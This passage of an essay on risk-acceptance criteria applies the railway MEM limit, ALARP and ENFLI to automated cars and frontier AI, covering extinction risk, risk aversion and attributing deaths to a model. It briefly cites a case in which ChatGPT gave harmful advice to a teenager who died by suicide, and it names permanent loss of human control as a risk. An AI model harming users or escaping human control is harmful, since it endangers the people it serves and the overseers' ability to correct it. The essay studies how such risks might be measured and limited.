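The article's alternative is ENFLI, short for "effectively no fleet incidents". Betschinske and colleagues credit the idea to a 2023 paper by Stellet, Ebel and Müller. The proposal seems to come from industry rather than from Fraunhofer IKS, because the programme for the institute's conference, *Safetronic 2025*, lists a talk by Susanne Ebel of the car parts supplier Bosch on acceptance criteria for AI-enhanced driver assistance.

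ENFLI requires critical events to be so improbable that none is expected in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime. It preferably counts violations of safety goals instead of deaths. In the functional safety standard ISO 26262, a safety goal is a requirement such as preventing unintended full braking. The standard grades these goals from ASIL A, the least critical, to ASIL D. In the simplest version of ENFLI, a violation at level D counts as one event, and a violation at each lower level counts a tenth as much as one at the level above, so a hundred violations at level B count as much as one at level D.

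The weights depend on expert judgement, and Fraunhofer IKS concedes that ENFLI may be unusable where no reasonable judgement is possible. The ASIL grades are also an imperfect guide, because engineers often assign them with the worst case in mind, while ENFLI needs averages, and because two malfunctions with the same grade can differ greatly in how often they hurt someone. The article allows finer weights for this reason, but these require even more judgement. For a new AI system with little field experience, experts may have few comparable cases to draw on.

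Someone must also decide what chance of an event counts as "not expected". If 10% is low enough, the fleet in the example can have one event per billion hours, but a 1% limit would allow only about one per 10 billion. Because the target depends on fleet size, a company with a million cars would have to make each one ten times safer than a company with 100,000 would. Ten companies of the smaller size could put the same million cars on the road at ten times the risk. MEM gives every passenger the same protection whatever the size of the manufacturer, which seems fairer to the passenger.

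### ALARP for complex models

Some AI products have no direct contact with the public, which makes MEM hard to apply to them. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, consider an image classifier that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. A missed crack could kill someone, but only if the weld fails and people are nearby. To use MEM, engineers would have to estimate the probability of that whole sequence and then decide how much of the plant's allowed risk to assign to the classifier.

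Di Francesco and colleagues instead define model risk as the expected cost of acting on the model's outputs. They compare the classifier alone, an inspector who is assumed to be perfect, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks any weld that the classifier flags for one of the two more serious defects. For a sound weld, the hybrid costs about £44 per picture and the inspector £350. For a cracked weld, the hybrid costs about £3,441 and the inspector £1,350, because the classifier sometimes passes a crack as sound. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is the better choice when at least about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

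By the same method, learning more about the classifier's reliability through further testing would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 pictures of welds with one serious type of defect. Di Francesco and colleagues treat the model risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than it is worth. The British test of gross disproportion is stricter, and with HSE's suggested upper factor of 10, the operator might have to spend up to about £51,000 on the same tests.

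## Applying the limit to general-purpose AI and catastrophic risk

An automated car does one task, and its accidents happen at an identifiable place and time. People use a general-purpose AI model for tutoring, medical questions, programming and sometimes crime, and its worst outcomes could kill far more people than any traffic accident. MEM's arithmetic still works for such a model, but some of the results are strange.

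### How developers decide what is acceptable

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, seldom state what probability of harm they would accept. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, crossing a threshold in Meta's 2025 framework stops a release or further development, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI link their thresholds to specific safety and security standards.

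Many developers also consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. The baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The paper likens this to GAMAB, but the two are only partly alike, because a French transport operator must pick a reference system with a good safety record, while an AI developer can choose almost any baseline. The paper's discussion of acceptance criteria also covers ALARP, but not MEM.

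In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argued for stating the acceptable risk directly. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit discourages motivated reasoning and lets engineers change the safety measures as they learn more. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and someone has to weigh the harms against the benefits of a technology with many uses.

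As a compromise, the paper recommends that companies set a risk threshold, model how dangerous capabilities could lead to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would cross the threshold. They would then rely mainly on capability tests. The paper's examples of other acceptance criteria include ALARP, but not GAMAB or MEM.

Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and companies must show that they meet it. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on companies governing themselves. They describe ALARP as the British approach to nuclear safety, but their four industries do not include railways, where MEM comes from.

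The EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical limit either. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk from high-risk AI systems "is judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, studied the drafts and concluded that this is a value judgement, which needs guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. They cite the example of medical devices, where the European Commission rejected an interpretation similar to ALARP and insisted that manufacturers reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the cost. Some consultants then advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

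The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer can therefore follow the code without producing a figure that a regulator could compare with the MEM limit. The MEM calculations below do not come from these sources.

### A billion users, or everyone at once

The MEM limit of 1 death per 100,000 people per year would allow a model with a billion users to kill 10,000 of them every year.

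TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a teaching text, warns that a large total number of deaths may cause public indignation even if no individual's risk has changed. In its example, technical faults in a car model kill 0.01 people a year on average if 1,000 cars are sold in the Netherlands, and 100 if 10 million are sold. Assuming one person per car, the individual risk is exactly the MEM limit in both cases.

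Suppose a model harms nobody in ordinary use but could cause an event that kills everyone. Each person's risk is then the chance of the event, so MEM permits a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. If that chance stayed the same for a century, it would add up to about 0.1%.

With about 8 billion people alive, the limit also permits some 80,000 scattered deaths a year. MEM treats these deaths and the 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction as equal because each person is equally likely to die in either case. The average number of deaths is also the same. But people could see 80,000 deaths a year and withdraw the system. With the extinction risk, there would almost certainly be no deaths in a given year, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Extinction would also prevent later generations from being born, which MEM leaves out because it measures only the risk to living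 individuals.

Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite". Even a negligible chance of one would then outweigh everything else. They turn to ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to avoid this problem, but no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer would never be allowed to stop reducing the risk.

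ALARP yields a figure if one counts only the people now alive. At HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million per prevented death, removing a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of extinction would be worth £80 billion a year. With the suggested upper factor of 10, developers might have to spend up to £800 billion a year, whereas MEM would not require them to spend anything.

### Differential risk aversion

Railway engineers correct for large accidents through differential risk aversion, which lowers the permitted individual risk for systems whose accidents could kill many people at once. The annex on ALARP, GAME and MEM in CENELEC's 2012 draft of EN 50126-2 includes a figure titled "Differential risk aversion". Haugen and Rausand list the attitude behind this correction, that one catastrophe is worse than many small accidents, among the influences on what risks people accept. Sykora (2018) gives a more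 practical reason to look beyond individual risk on the railways. People usually spend little time on any one railway structure, such as a bridge, so limits on individual risk matter less there and limits on group risk largely determine how reliable it must be.

Extending the correction to AI requires choosing the number of deaths at which the limit starts to fall and how steeply it falls. The table shows how much the limit depends on these choices. The curves are illustrative and are not CENELEC's.

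| Where the limit starts to fall | How steeply it falls | Permitted yearly chance of killing 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain MEM) | Not at all | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 deaths | Tenfold for every hundredfold rise in deaths | About 1 in 900 million |
| 10,000 deaths | Tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths | 1 in 80 billion |
| 100 deaths | Tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths | 1 in 8 trillion |

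One could also start from HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents with 50 or more deaths. If the limit fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the permitted chance of extinction would be 1 in 800 billion per year.

All of these figures are hard to defend. A railway accident may kill hundreds of people, and extending a curve from there to 8 billion deaths means assuming that the same attitude holds for events tens of millions of times larger. With a starting point of 100 deaths, the choice between the two slopes changes the answer by a factor of about 9,000. No one could show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 8 trillion either, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far greater. Differential risk aversion is a good reason to make the limit for extinction stricter than 1 in 100,000, but we can't extend it far enough to work out how much stricter.

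### Estimating a risk without accident records

No one can show from experience that the yearly chance of extinction is below even the plain MEM limit. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 300,000 years without extinction, according to the formula used for test driving.

Nuclear regulators have a milder version of this problem. Behrens and Özcan report that operators in the United States must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. Engineers estimate the second figure by tracing the ways a plant could fail and combining the probabilities of the individual steps, because large releases are too rare to measure their frequency directly.

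Researchers have started to do the same for AI. One method described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* divides a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, into steps and estimates how the attack would go without AI. It then uses benchmark results as a proxy for how much a model would help the attacker, and combines the estimates for each step into an overall estimate. Researchers have built nine cyber risk models this way. The method is less promising for a loss of human control over AI, for which there are no relevant historical data. Analysts can ask experts for probabilities instead, but it is unclear how far to trust the answers.

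Rough estimates may be enough to reject a model, but with evidence this poor, MEM is likely to be less useful for approving one. If experts put the yearly chance of extinction anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the model fails MEM on every estimate. If their estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the result is unclear because only some of the estimates exceed the limit. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty, which many of their frameworks lack. A tenfold margin would lower the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and a regulator could approve the model only if the estimates fell below that.

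### Tracing deaths to one system

Deaths connected with a general-purpose model are much harder to count than deaths in a train crash, where investigators usually know which railway was involved. If a model has a billion users and 1% of them die each year from all causes, the 10,000 extra deaths that MEM permits would raise the total of 10 million by only 0.1%. Mortality statistics would probably not reveal them, so investigators would have to examine individual cases.

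MEM can be difficult to apply even to a well-documented case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, in which the model gave harmful advice. The conversations were spread over many chats, so testing single answers could easily have missed the danger. Applying MEM would require deciding whether the boy would have lived without the model, which may be impossible to know.

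Other deaths may involve several systems. An attacker might write malware with one company's model and phishing emails with another's, then shut down a hospital. One solution is to count each death in full against every system without which it would not have happened. The systems' totals would then add up to more than the actual number of deaths, but no developer could escape the limit by pointing to another's contribution. Regulators would still need much better records, since reporting to the main AI incident databases is voluntary.

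### Who gets a share?

If each of about twenty systems gets an equal share of the baseline, someone must decide whether an AI "system" is a model, a developer's whole range of models, or all of AI. Suppose there are ten developers with three models each. The last column assumes that each unit reaches its limit through an independent risk of extinction alone.

| What counts as one system | Deaths permitted per 100,000 people per year | Permitted chance of extinction over a century |
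|---|---|---|
| All of AI | 1 | 0.1% |
| Each developer | 10 | About 1% |
| Each model | 30 | About 3% |

If the limit applies to each model separately, AI as a whole may cause more deaths than the baseline of 20 per 100,000. A developer could also gain a new allowance by splitting one model into two.

A single allowance for all of AI is the most defensible choice for extinction risk. Everyone is exposed to a catastrophe caused by any developer's model, whether or not they use it, whereas few people travel on every railway. But someone would have to divide the allowance among competing companies in several countries, and no authority has the power to do that.

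MEM accounts for the combined risk from a single model better than current practice does. Developers mostly judge biological, cyber and other risks separately and leave it unclear whether several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Under MEM, all deaths count towards the same limit, so a model with eight independent ways of killing people, each at half the limit, would have about four times the permitted risk.

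### Harms other than death

Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud, discrimination, invasion of privacy and manipulation, do not kill anyone directly. A cyberattack that wiped out a million people's savings would not count under MEM unless somebody died as a result.

MEM's restriction to deaths need not be a fault, because other rules can cover other harms, just as a railway has separate rules for noise. This defence is weaker for a permanent loss of human control. Feakins and colleagues mention total disempowerment alongside existential catastrophe, yet MEM would permit it, even if it were certain to happen, as long as everyone survived. Anyone who considers this among the worst possible outcomes needs another criterion for it.

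### People who gain nothing

A train passenger accepts some risk in return for a journey. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2026) discusses environmental risks of death to people who do not benefit from the activity that causes them, such as someone who breathes the pollution from a nearby factory. AI could create the same problem on a much larger scale. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot could die in a pandemic that a terrorist engineered with a model's help.

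MEM's ceiling gives bystanders some protection, but it is the same for them as for paying customers, even though nobody asks bystanders for consent.

A regulator could set a lower limit for bystanders than for users. There is precedent for protecting some groups more strictly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that American oil and gas facilities must meet tighter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Extinction, however, would kill users and bystanders alike, so if the limit for bystanders were 1 in a million, developers would in practice have to meet it for everyone.

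### A limit that does not depend on rivals

MEM has several advantages for AI. Unlike GAMAB, it does not require comparison with an existing system, so it can be applied to a model with new abilities. The limit is fixed in advance, so a developer cannot choose a convenient baseline afterwards. It also protects each person equally.

The MEM limit's most important advantage is that it does not loosen when other developers are reckless. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If no other dangerous model exists, releasing it raises the total annual chance from zero to 10%. If rivals' models already carry a combined chance of 90%, and the risks are independent, releasing it raises the total only from 90% to 91%. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but its marginal risk is a tenth as large in the second. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the model's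 own risk is 10,000 times the MEM limit in both cases.

Judging each model by its marginal risk can also let total risk rise in small steps. If each developer accepts 10% more risk than the latest model on the market carries, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly riskier than what was already available.

Still, marginal risk is the right measure for some questions. A model that repeats instructions for making a poison may add very little danger if a library book already contains them. If the MEM limit applied to the net change in deaths, which is the more sensible reading for automated cars, a developer could similarly argue that its model adds no deaths because attackers would otherwise use a rival's model.

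Automated cars replace human drivers and so prevent the accidents those drivers would have caused, but a rival's AI model usually stays in use after a new one appears. For catastrophic risk, it therefore makes more sense to count all the deaths a model could cause, without subtracting those that rivals might have caused.

If only one company accepts this strict limit, the total risk could rise, because customers may move to a more dangerous model when the company withholds its own. The limit would work better if a regulator imposed it on every developer, much as the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation.
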